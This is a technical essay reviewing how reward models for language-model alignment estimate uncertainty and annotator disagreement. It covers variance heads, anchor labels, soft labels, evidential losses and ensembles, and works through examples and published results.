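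Li and colleagues noticed that the model could soften the penalty for a wrong ranking by inflating the variance. They therefore added half the sum of the logarithms of the two variances to the loss. Two further terms require a minimum gap between winner and loser and keep the scores close to zero. The average accuracy on four image benchmarks shows how much this mattered for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

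| Training loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thurstone loss only | 52.0% |
| All terms except the variance penalty | 68.7% |
| All terms except the minimum gap | 71.4% |
| All terms except the pull towards zero | 71.6% |
| All terms | 73.5% |

With the Thurstone loss alone, the model was barely better than chance. The slopes suggest that this happened because about half of the rankings are wrong early in training, and wrong rankings raise the variance more than correct ones lower it. A large variance then weakens the slope for the means, as it does with ratings. However, the mean-and-variance version of DPL trained without such a penalty and matched Bradley-Terry on helpfulness.

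The variance penalty resembles the ½ log v term in the Gaussian likelihood loss but has a different effect. With ratings, the squared error divided by the variance balances that term at the true variance. The Thurstone loss is already lowest at the true preference probability, so adding the penalty moves the minimum away from it. For example, a pair with a gap of 1 and variances of 1 has a winning probability of 0.76. If the gap is held fixed and the penalty has a weight of 0.05, the loss is lowest when the reported variances are 0.59 each, which raises the predicted probability to 0.82. In a pure Thurstone model with free means, the penalty would shrink all the means and variances towards zero together. SURE-LRM's fixed variance and minimum gap prevent this, so the final scale depends on settings the developer chose.

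Li and colleagues tested the learned variance on 2,000 pairs from the training data. It was 24% higher on wrongly ranked pairs than on correctly ranked ones, and keeping only the half with the lowest variance raised accuracy from 79.4% to 90.1%. But the loss directly raises the variance on errors in the training data, and Li and colleagues rightly say that this is not a test of calibration on new data. More encouragingly, the learned variance averaged 0.24 where people were least confident and 0.07 where they were most confident.

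### Computing the variance from several rewards

A reward model can also do without a free variance output. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give each response several scores, which might stand for qualities such as brevity or formality. The model estimates from a user's earlier choices how much weight that user puts on each score. To compare two responses, it takes the gap between them on each score. The weighted average of these gaps is the predicted gap for the pair, and their weighted variance is the uncertainty of that prediction.

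Suppose a user weights two qualities equally, and response A leads by 3 on one and trails by 1 on the other. The mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4. If A led by 1 on both, the mean gap would still be 1, but the variance would be 0. Lee and colleagues insert the mean and variance into the approximation given for PURM to get the probability that the user prefers A. They call the negative logarithm of this probability a variance-attenuated Bradley-Terry loss. The probability is 0.65 in the conflicting case and 0.73 in the consistent one.

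This design limits the freedom that makes a separate head hard to interpret, because training cannot raise the variance on a misranked pair without also changing the scores behind it. Users who care about only one quality help to fix the scale, because their variance is zero and their loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The design also narrows the meaning of the variance to conflict between qualities that one user cares about. The variance would be zero for a response that divides people for a reason none of the scores captures.

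Replacing the loss with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.6% on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, and from 62.9% to 61.1% on a set of summaries. Lee and colleagues also compared predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies. On PRISM, which contains feedback from real users, the average discrepancy was 0.027 for their model and 0.084 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. On the summaries, their model's discrepancy was lower with 100 training comparisons per user (0.076 against 0.135) but slightly higher with 150 (0.122 against 0.116). The standard model ignores differences between users, so personalisation may account for much of the improvement. None of these measurements compares the reported variance with a known one.

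## Adding labels that fix the variance

A variance learned from comparisons has no fixed unit, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Fixing the unit requires labels that place a response, or the gap between two responses, on a scale shared across prompts. Developers can collect these labels from people or generate them with other models. Generated labels are far cheaper, but they may not contain the disagreement that the variance should describe.

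### Several votes per comparison

The most obvious extra label is another vote on the same pair. With enough votes, the share of annotators who chose A accurately estimates the preference probability. But that probability still determines only the ratio of the gap to the combined spread.

Most datasets also have few votes per pair. HelpSteer2 has 3.5 on average, according to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. PersonalLLM has ten, but they come from reward models, not people. Halpern and colleagues prove that having few votes adds the same constant to every model's expected squared error. The minimum therefore stays at the true share, and training on noisy soft labels is sound. But for a pair with a true share of 0.6, the constant is 0.24 divided by the number of annotators, or 0.06 with MultiPref's four, so a measured error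 of 0.06 could come from a perfect model.

Soft labels usually improve the predicted probabilities. Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on soft labels and on majority votes. Soft labels gave the lower Brier score on RewardBench in five of the six comparisons. On MultiPref with the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the score was 0.203 with soft labels and 0.244 with majority votes.

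Discarding every pair with a tied vote weakens the soft labels, though, because it removes many of the most divided pairs. Suppose four people vote on each of many pairs with a true share of 0.6. About 35% of the votes end two to two, and the average share among the remaining pairs is 0.65. A model trained on them would learn to understate the disagreement.

### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the unit by adding two yes-or-no labels to individual responses. Each label, which they call an anchor, records whether the response's quality reaches a threshold. The lower threshold might mean "acceptable" and the higher one "excellent". The thresholds stay the same across prompts.

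As in the Thurstone model, the quality of a response is a draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that it reaches a threshold τ is

q = Φ((m − τ) / s)

If we write z for the value at which Φ(z) equals q, this becomes m − τ = s · z. Two thresholds give two such equations, and subtracting one from the other gives

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = τ₁ + s · z₁

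Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response reaches them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Then z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.52, so the standard deviation is 1/1.81 = 0.55, the mean is 0.55 × 1.28 = 0.71, and the variance is 0.31.

The labels need two thresholds to fix the variance. With a single threshold at 0, the probability of reaching it depends only on m/s, so doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave the anchor probabilities and votes unchanged. Adding a second threshold provides a fixed distance for measuring the spread.

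#### The normal assumption

The formula depends more heavily on the assumption that ratings are normally distributed than the Gaussian likelihood loss does. For the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, with thresholds at 2.5 and 3.5, the shares of ratings that reach the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. The formula then gives the correct mean of 3 but a variance of 3.9, when the true variance is 0.8. With thresholds at 1.5 and 4.5, all five ratings fall between them, and the formula gives a variance of zero.

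The estimate is even worse when responses are polarised. If half of the annotators give a 1 and half give a 5, the probability that a rating exceeds the threshold is 0.5 at both 2 and 4. Then z₁ equals z₂, so the estimated spread is infinite. The Gaussian likelihood loss would recover the true variance of 4 from the same ratings.

#### The joint loss

The two anchors sort responses into three classes: below both thresholds, between them and above both. In the example with thresholds 0 and 1, the class probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The anchor loss is the logarithmic score of the class that occurred, and the full loss is

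soft-label comparison loss + λ × anchor loss

where λ sets the weight of the anchors. Fang and colleagues used 0.1 for their language-model experiments. If we double the mean and spread in the example, the comparison loss stays the same as long as we double those of the other responses too. But the average anchor loss rises from 0.90 to 1.19, because the model now puts too little probability on the middle class.

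They also prove that the estimated means and spreads converge to the true ones as both datasets grow. The smaller dataset limits the guaranteed rate of convergence, so a million comparisons cannot make up for a tiny set of anchors. The rate also gets much slower as the number of input features rises. For moderately smooth functions of ten features, halving the error could take 128 times as many labels, and a language model's internal representation has thousands of features. The theorem therefore shows that the method works in principle, but developers cannot use it to work out how many labels they need.

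In a simulation where each prompt and response was a list of ten numbers, the anchored model recovered both the true means and the true spreads, while a model trained only on comparisons did not. The anchored model still did clearly better even when the researchers randomly changed 40% of the anchor labels.

### Experiments with language models

For the real experiments, Fang and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. Each anchored model got its labels either from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, or from one of two language-model judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judges rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and the response's score was a weighted sum of those ratings. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores on the training data.

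The table gives Brier scores on RewardBench, where always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. "Gaussian" is the mean-and-variance model without anchors.

| Model size and training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.216 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 0.204 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.198 |
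| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 0.222 | 0.237 | 0.205 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 0.239 | 0.236 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.223 |
| 8B, MultiPref | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.158 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 0.117 | 0.132 |

At 1 billion parameters, the plain Gaussian model is no better than Bradley-Terry, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that a variance head needs anchors to be useful. At 8 billion, however, the Gaussian model beats Bradley-Terry on both datasets, and on HelpSteer2 it also beats two of the three anchored models. Anchors help in most other cases, and they still help the 1-billion models when only half the anchor labels are available.

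Next, 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref chose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model used in place of human judges, scored the anchored models' choices higher than the others'. The scores rose further when the anchored model ranked responses by a low quantile of its distribution instead of the mean. In reinforcement learning with PPO, policies trained on the anchored rewards continued to perform well, while those trained on the plain Gaussian or hard-label rewards soon got worse.

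#### Help from a stronger scorer

These results don't show that identifying the variance caused the improvement. The Skywork scorer has a Brier score of 0.060 and an accuracy of 93.1% on RewardBench, far better than any model it helped to train. Its anchors contain information about which responses are good, and that could improve the smaller model's scores even if identifying the variance didn't help.

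A fair test would give the same anchors to a model with a fixed spread, but the experiments don't include this baseline. The low-quantile results are more convincing because they compare two uses of the same trained model. They suggest that the spread contains useful information, though not necessarily about disagreement.

### What thresholds on a model's score measure

In the theory, two people can put the same response in different classes, and this variation shows the spread. Skywork gives each response a single score, and the DeepSeek judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make their output repeatable. Each response therefore has one class, even if people strongly disagree about it.

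With the anchor loss alone, the spread would describe how well the network can predict Skywork's scores, as two extreme cases illustrate. A network that could not tell responses apart would give each one a 75% chance of reaching the lower threshold and a 25% chance of reaching the higher one. If Skywork's scores are roughly normal, the formula then gives a spread equal to the standard deviation of those scores over the whole dataset. A network that could predict Skywork perfectly would put every response in its correct class with certainty, which requires a spread near zero for every response between the thresholds.

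Suppose Skywork places a political joke and a bean recipe in the middle class, and the network can easily predict both. The anchor loss pushes both spreads towards zero, although people disagree much more about the joke. The soft labels push them up. For example, if the anchors fix two means 1 apart and 60% of people prefer the better response, the combined spread should be 3.95. The trained spreads are a compromise that depends on λ, and they mix human disagreement with the network's uncertainty about another model's score.

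That mixture could still be a useful warning. When the network cannot predict a strong scorer's scores, its own score is more likely to be wrong, which would explain why low quantiles worked well. But the spread is not a measure of how much people disagree.

Fang and colleagues also find that anchors weaken the correlation between the reported means and spreads, which they take as evidence that anchors separate quality from uncertainty. But the true correlation is unknown, so a weaker one is not necessarily more accurate. Comparing the reported spreads with the spread of human ratings in HelpSteer2, which has several ratings per response, would be a much better test.

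### What repeated human labels add

Anchors from randomly chosen people would contain the missing variation, but estimating the spread of a single response this way takes many people. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the true spread is 0.55, and an estimate from 100 people would typically be off by about 0.06. Fine-grained ratings from the same people would reduce the error to about 0.04. With five people, there is a 59% chance that all of them place the response above the lower threshold, and then the formula gives no useful answer.

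A network can pool labels from similar responses, so a developer doesn't need 100 people to judge each one. The developer does need different people to judge the responses, and a dataset that keeps each person's answer.

Human anchors would also vary with how strict each annotator is, which comparisons don't capture, so the joint loss would again combine two different quantities. A developer could collect several labels from each annotator to estimate their strictness and subtract it.

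#### Evidence from individual ratings

Zhang and colleagues show which labels help a reward model detect real disagreement between annotators. The table gives each model's AUROC for telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, where guessing scores 0.5. All the models have 8 billion parameters and were trained on each annotator's judgements.

| Training labels and model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
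|---|---|---|
| Winner only, Bradley-Terry | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Winner only, mean and variance | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Strength of preference, mean and variance | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Individual ratings, one probability per rating | not available | 0.648 |

The Bradley-Terry models did slightly worse than guessing. The best result, 0.648, came from combining the most detailed labels, which were five-point ratings by individual people, with a model that can represent a polarised response. This agrees with the algebra, but the score is still modest. The test may explain part of the shortfall, because three to five annotators can agree by chance on a response that divides the wider population.

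The ratings-trained model also helped identify divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 prompts the model marked as most divisive, Zhang and colleagues found 21 where some models complied and others refused, and eight that were ambiguous.

One study found that an AI judge is a poor substitute for several people. On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). Anchors from such a judge would probably miss much of the disagreement.

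### Graded comparisons

Some datasets record how much better the preferred response was. For their mean-and-variance model, Zhang and colleagues treat a quality gap below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. These cut-offs work like anchors on the gap. If 60% of people prefer A at least slightly and 40% prefer it significantly, the same formula gives a gap of 1 and a combined spread of 1.97.

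With graded labels, three responses to a prompt can be enough to separate the variances. Suppose the combined variances are 2 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 5 for B and C. Then A and B must each have a variance of 1, and C must have a variance of 4. This still assumes that the qualities vary independently. Zhang and colleagues relax that assumption by treating a high share of ties as a sign that people's opinions of the two responses rise and fall together.

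*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the cut-offs from data instead of setting them by hand. In a model with variances, learned cut-offs would leave one overall unit free, since we could double all the cut-offs, means and spreads together without changing the predictions. But every prompt shares the same cut-offs, so the unit could no longer differ between prompts. A developer could then compare disagreement about jokes with disagreement about recipes, provided people mean the same thing by "slightly better" for both.

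### Good, normal and bad

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same labels as the two-anchor method but doesn't assume a normal distribution. Its reward model gives a probability to each score from 1 to 9. Annotators mark responses as bad, normal or good, and training encourages scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, respectively. These labels give the scores a meaning that comparisons alone cannot. The model can also represent a response that half of people find good and half find bad.

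However, both the loss and the labels discourage an honest spread. The comparison part of the loss maximises the probability that the winner's score exceeds the loser's. Chen and colleagues prove that this pushes the winner's score towards 9 and the loser's towards 1, which they consider an advantage because it separates good responses from bad ones. If the same response always wins, the loss is lowest when the model is certain that the winner scores 9 and the loser scores 1, even if people would give the two responses a wide range of scores.

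For general prompts, the quality labels come from GPT-4o's average marks, corrected where a program or known answer could reveal a mistake. For role-play, six experts labelled the responses, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed on it. Each response gets only one label in both cases, so the dataset doesn't record how much people disagreed.

The quality labels improved calibration. On RewardBench, the average difference between the 32-billion-parameter model's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. This test compares the model's probabilities with one verified quality level per response, so it doesn't show whether a wide distribution means that people disagree.

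Chen and colleagues propose allowing several levels for an ambiguous response. A response marked both normal and good could then receive any score from 4 to 9. But this range doesn't record how many people chose each level, so a model that confidently predicts 9 would satisfy it as well as one that splits its probability evenly between the two levels. Training on the share of people who chose each level would fix this.

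### Information about the annotators

Knowing who gave each label can help to explain why votes differ. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry model by a factor that depends on the annotator:

P(A beats B) = σ(k · (r(A) − r(B)))

The factor k is called the annotator's rationality. With a gap of 1, an annotator with k = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with k = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. At k = 0 the choice is random, and a negative k means the annotator tends to choose the worse response.

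Doubling every factor and halving every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is undetermined in this model too. Liu and colleagues solve this by fixing the weight of one annotator characteristic and estimating the rest. In PRISM, which contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, annotators aged 55 to 64 had factors 0.28 higher than the baseline group, while fluent English added only 0.009.

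This factor describes annotators rather than responses, so it cannot show that a joke is more divisive than a recipe. The model can also treat unusual taste as poor judgement. If most annotators like detailed answers, it may give a low factor to a minority who consistently prefer short ones.

#### Confidence intervals for the score

Liu and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each score. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary if they collected a new dataset of the same size, so it describes uncertainty from limited data. Its width shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, however much people disagree.

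In one example, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183, so the researchers declared a tie. They calculated the interval by adding the two scores' variances, which assumes independent errors. They justified this by noting that different language models wrote the reviews. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so a mistake in a weight affects both and partly cancels in the difference, which probably makes the interval too wide.

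In simulations, where the assumptions hold, the intervals for individual scores contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. With real data, choosing responses by the lower end of the interval instead of the score usually gave a small improvement. With 128 candidates, the average reward that a separate model gave the chosen responses rose from 244.3 to 249.7.

### Sets of reward functions

Halpern and colleagues avoid the variance by training several reward functions and requiring that the weighted share of functions preferring answer A to answer B match the share of people who do. They call this pairwise calibration. If 60% of people prefer a long answer to a short one, functions with a combined weight of 60% should too.

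The functions do not describe real groups. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Pairwise votes cannot distinguish the two populations, but complete rankings from individuals could.

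A spread calculated from the functions' scores would also be arbitrary. Each function only has to put responses in the right order, so we could multiply one function's scores by ten without changing how it ranks them. The honest report here is the share of functions that rank one response above another.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally hard, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set can come close. Their practical method adds one function at a time and trains each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four functions had lower calibration error than any single function that always picks one winner. That is a fairly weak baseline, because such a function can only output 0 or 1, even when the true share is 0.6. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels would be a stronger baseline, because it can output 0.6.

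### Which labels to pay for

The table estimates the cost of labelling 1,000 prompts with two responses each, or three for graded comparisons, when five people judge each item:

| Label | Human judgements | What it determines about the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of each pair | 5,000 | Only the ratio of the gap to the combined spread |
| Strength of preference, three responses per prompt | 15,000 | Each response's variance, if tastes are normal and independent |
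| Bad, normal or good | 10,000 | Each response's variance, if quality is normal |
| Five-point rating | 10,000 | Each response's variance, for ratings of any shape |
| Thresholds on another model's score | 0 | Mostly how predictable that score is |

Judging a response on a five-point scale probably takes little longer than choosing between bad, normal and good, and it removes the need to assume a normal distribution. For a new dataset, I would collect and store every individual rating. A developer who already has many comparisons can have several people rate a random sample of the responses, train on both kinds of label, and hold out some of the rated responses to check the variance. Anchors from another model are a reasonable way to improve the scores, but developers who use them should call the spread something else.

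## Uncertainty from too little data: ensembles, Bayesian heads and evidential losses

With enough individual ratings, a variance head can learn how much people disagree about a response, but not how far the reward model's score might be off because of limited data. Suppose ratings of bean recipes have a variance of 0.8. The Gaussian likelihood loss is lowest at 0.8 whether the dataset contains ten recipes or a million, although the scores of a model trained on ten are much less reliable. If the dataset contains no recipes, the loss doesn't constrain the variance on recipes, and the head outputs whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

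Evidential deep learning tries to fix this by having the model report a distribution over the possible means or probabilities. A wide distribution is supposed to indicate ignorance. The method needs only one network and one pass per response, but it uses the same training labels as before, and those labels don't contain information about how wide the distribution should be.

### Why single labels do not reveal ignorance

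An ordinary reward model reports one probability that response A beats response B, such as 0.6. An evidential model reports a distribution over that probability. After training on thousands of similar pairs, it should put all the weight on 0.6. After only a handful, it might give equal weight to 0.3 and 0.9, which also average 0.6.

There are two obvious ways to score such a report against a vote. We can calculate the loss for each probability in the report and average the results, or we can average the probabilities first and calculate the loss once. The table gives the expected Brier score of each when 60% of annotators prefer A:

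| Report | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 or 1, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first method adds the variance of the report to the loss, just as squared error on a sampled score does, so the report that minimizes the loss always puts all its probability on a single value. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove this for all convex losses, including the logarithmic score, in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. After three votes, two for A, the best report is complete certainty that the probability of a vote for A is 2/3.

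The second method ignores the spread, so every distribution with the right mean scores equally well. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method has more than one optimal report for the distributions that evidential models usually use for classification and regression.

A different loss would not help. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another is sure that it has either two heads or two tails and thinks these equally likely. Both give a single toss a 50% chance of coming up heads. Whatever loss scores their reports against that toss, they expect the same average loss from any given report. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, so no loss can make each of them do strictly better by reporting their own belief.

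This argument follows directly from the definition of expected loss in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023). The paper's theorems are worded more strongly: under certain conditions, no loss on second-order reports is even proper. That seems too strong, because the Brier score of the report's mean meets one set of these conditions and is still proper, since no report has a lower expected loss than the true belief. But it isn't strictly proper, and it can't train the report's spread because it ignores it.

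Two tosses of the same coin would separate the two beliefs. The first person expects the tosses to match half the time, and the second expects them always to match. Two votes on the same pair of responses can help in a similar way. Suppose a network cannot distinguish pairs with a true probability of 0.3 from an equal number with 0.9. Two annotators would agree on 70% of these pairs, compared with 52% if every pair had a probability of 0.6. A model trained to predict agreement could learn how much the true probability varies among pairs that look alike to the network. A developer would still learn nothing about kinds of response that are missing from the data.

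### What the penalty decides

Most evidential methods add a penalty that keeps the report from shrinking to a point. The penalty grows as the report moves away from a uniform distribution, and the developer chooses its weight, λ. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out what the best report then is. For yes-or-no votes and the logarithmic score, it is

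Beta(1 + q/λ, 1 + (1 − q)/λ)

where q is the true probability. The Beta distribution is the standard way to describe a belief about a probability. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, each vote for A adds 1 to the first number, and each vote for B adds 1 to the second. So the best report is the belief of someone who has seen exactly 1/λ votes. With q = 0.6 and λ = 0.1, it is Beta(7, 5), which has a standard deviation of 0.14. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.05. The number of votes in the dataset doesn't appear in the formula.

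Shen and colleagues saw the same behaviour in image classifiers. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the reported ignorance stayed almost constant. The reported label noise changed with λ, although it should be a fixed property of the data.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, one prior covers the whole dataset, and its influence fades as data accumulate. Bengs and colleagues note that the evidential penalty applies to every training example separately, so its influence never fades. Yet it seems to fade in their simulation of coin tosses, where, with λ = 1, the entropy of the report (a measure of its spread) falls from 8.19 bits at 100 tosses of a fair coin to 3.2 bits at 100,000. These values match a calculation with one penalty for the whole dataset, so the simulation apparently tested ordinary Bayesian updating. Shen and colleagues also found an error in the 2022 proofs, which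 set the entropy of a single point to 0 instead of minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive λ prevents a complete collapse to a point. The method is still flawed despite these two problems, since the exact formula shows that the best report has a fixed width.

#### A standard for honest ignorance

To judge a report of ignorance, we need to know what it should equal. As a practical reference, Jürgens and colleagues propose the spread of predictions for an input when the same ordinary model is trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. This spread shows how much the predictions depend on the particular data the model received. It also depends on the network and the training method, so it isn't the one true measure of ignorance, but it shrinks with more data.

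They approximated this reference with 100 simulated datasets of yes-or-no labels and compared it with evidential models. With the average of the losses and no penalty, the models reported almost no uncertainty. A penalty widened the reports, but they remained far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. None of the six values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5, fixed the mismatch. With the loss of the average, 40 training runs on the same 1,000 examples gave widely different reports, because many reports were equally good and only the starting weights determined which one the network reached.

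Jürgens and colleagues call the penalty an "uncertainty budget". The weight λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples, and training can only distribute it among them.

### Evidential regression

The best-known evidential method for numerical labels is deep evidential regression, which Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Deep Evidential Regression*. A reward model trained on ratings could use it directly. For each response, the network outputs four numbers: the predicted score γ, a scale β, and two amounts of evidence, ν for the mean and α for the variance. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

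label disagreement = β / (α − 1)

model ignorance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The second is the first divided by ν, just as the average of ν independent ratings has 1/ν the variance of a single rating.

The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood under the average of all the normal distributions that the report allows. This average is a Student's t-distribution centred on γ, with squared width β(1 + ν)/(να), and α controls how heavy its tails are.

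Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, noticed that ν and β affect the likelihood only through this width. Many combinations of the two therefore fit every rating equally well. For α = 3 and a squared width of 4/3, they include:

| ν | β | Reported disagreement | Reported ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
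| 1/9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The total is 2 in every row. The ratings determine the total, but they say nothing about how to divide it.

Amini and colleagues add the penalty λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), where y is the rating, to discourage strong evidence for wrong predictions. But noisy ratings always leave some error, so lowering ν always reduces the penalty, and the network can adjust β to keep the likelihood unchanged. The complete loss is therefore lowest as ν approaches zero, where the model attributes all the variance to a lack of data, however much data it was trained on.

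#### What the output tracks

In practice, training stops long before ν reaches zero. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 small networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3. Where the early errors were large, the penalty quickly pushed ν down. As the fit improved, this effect weakened, and ν stayed near the value it had reached. They conclude that reported ignorance mostly tracks how fast the mean converged at each point during training.

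The networks correctly reported high ignorance outside the range of the training data. But the reported noise peaked at a standard deviation of about 0.7, when the true value was 3 everywhere. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, as expected, because the ratings do determine it. In another test, the noise was much larger on one side of a narrow peak than on the other, and the networks reported some of the noise on the noisier side as ignorance.

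The original benchmark could not detect these problems. On nine standard datasets, evidential regression had the best log-likelihood, or statistically tied for it, against ensembles and dropout, and it was three to four times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. But the likelihood depends only on the total distribution, so all three rows of the table above would get the same score.

#### The case for using it anyway

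Meinert and colleagues suggest treating the method as a heuristic and checking it carefully on each application, rather than abandoning it. If a high uncertainty value just sends a case to a human, its exact size matters less than whether the right cases get high values. Evidential regression also needs no examples of unfamiliar data during training.

Shen and colleagues also find that evidential classifiers can be useful detectors of unfamiliar images. They explain that training makes the sum of the outputs large on familiar inputs, as an existing family of detectors does by design. Detection improved as λ decreased, even though this raises the model's reported certainty on familiar inputs. The best setting for detection therefore does not make the reported amount of ignorance correct.

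This suggests using a reward model's evidential output only to rank responses, and only after testing the ranking on a policy's own responses.

### Ensembles

An ensemble measures ignorance by how much several reward models' scores differ, so no single model has to report it. This approximates the reference of Jürgens and colleagues, which uses many models trained on fresh datasets. The ensemble needs less compute and data because it trains only a few models, all on one dataset.

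If an ensemble's members train on the same data with different random seeds, the spread of their scores reflects only the randomness of training. Bootstrapping also captures some of the uncertainty from limited data. It trains each member on a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with repeats, which leaves out about 37% of them. Neither method can reveal an error that all the members share. If annotators consistently overlooked a certain kind of factual mistake, every member would learn not to penalize it.

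Small ensembles also give noisy estimates of spread. If scores are normally distributed across possible members, a standard deviation estimated from five members is typically off by about 35%, and one from twenty by about 16%. A low spread on one response may therefore be due to chance, and a policy that searches for responses with high scores and low spread will tend to find responses whose spread is low by chance.

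#### Cheaper versions

Training and running ten large reward models takes a lot of compute and storage. An adapter ensemble instead keeps one frozen language model and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical low-rank adapter might have 65,536 weights, 0.4% of the layer's 16.8 million. The adapters therefore need little storage, but each member still has to process every response. The members also share almost all their weights, so they probably make many of the same errors.

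Dropout needs only one trained model. It switches off random parts of the network on each pass, so repeated passes over the same response give different scores. But the spread of those scores depends on the dropout rate, which the developer sets, much as λ sets the width of an evidential report. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score and dropout removes it 10% of the time, with the usual rescaling to keep the average at 2. This adds a variance of 2² × 0.1/0.9 = 0.44. If the feature's weight stays the same, the variance is still 0.44 after training on a million more comparisons.

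A third option is distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the spread of an ensemble. Shen and colleagues trained image classifiers on random subsets of the data, then trained an evidential network on their predicted probabilities. This avoids the impossibility argument because the network is trained on a sample of probabilities for each input, not just a label. On the CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 datasets, the distilled network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and wrong answers, and its reported ignorance fell as the data grew. The developer still has to train the ensemble, but only needs to run one network afterwards.

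#### Does the spread predict errors?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned a bootstrapped ensemble of reward models from one pretrained language model, giving each member a different initial final layer. The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated. But the spread among its members correlated only weakly with the reward model's errors, and using it to choose new comparisons for labelling worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

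Reward models have improved much since 2022, so the result may not hold for current ones. But the suspected cause still applies, because developers normally fine-tune all ensemble members from the same model. Adapter ensembles are especially vulnerable to it.

### The offset problem

More recent reward models do disagree in their scores, but much of the disagreement can be meaningless. Comparisons leave a constant free on every prompt, and each ensemble member can settle on a different one. Suppose three members score responses A and B as follows:

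| Member | Score of A | Score of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 1 |

The ensemble members agree perfectly about the comparison, and training a policy on any of them would push it in the same direction, even though their scores for A have a high sample variance of 16.

The ten identically trained models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* show how large this effect can be. The table gives average variances across the ten models on the four parts of RewardBench:

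| Prompts | Score of the better response | Gap between the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the two responses' scores varied independently and by the same amount, the gap between them would have twice the variance of one score. On reasoning prompts that would be 9.42, about a hundred times the actual value, so nearly all of the variation on those prompts moves both scores together. A developer who used raw score variance would conclude that reasoning scores are less reliable than chat scores (4.71 against 4.22), but the variance of the gaps suggests the opposite.

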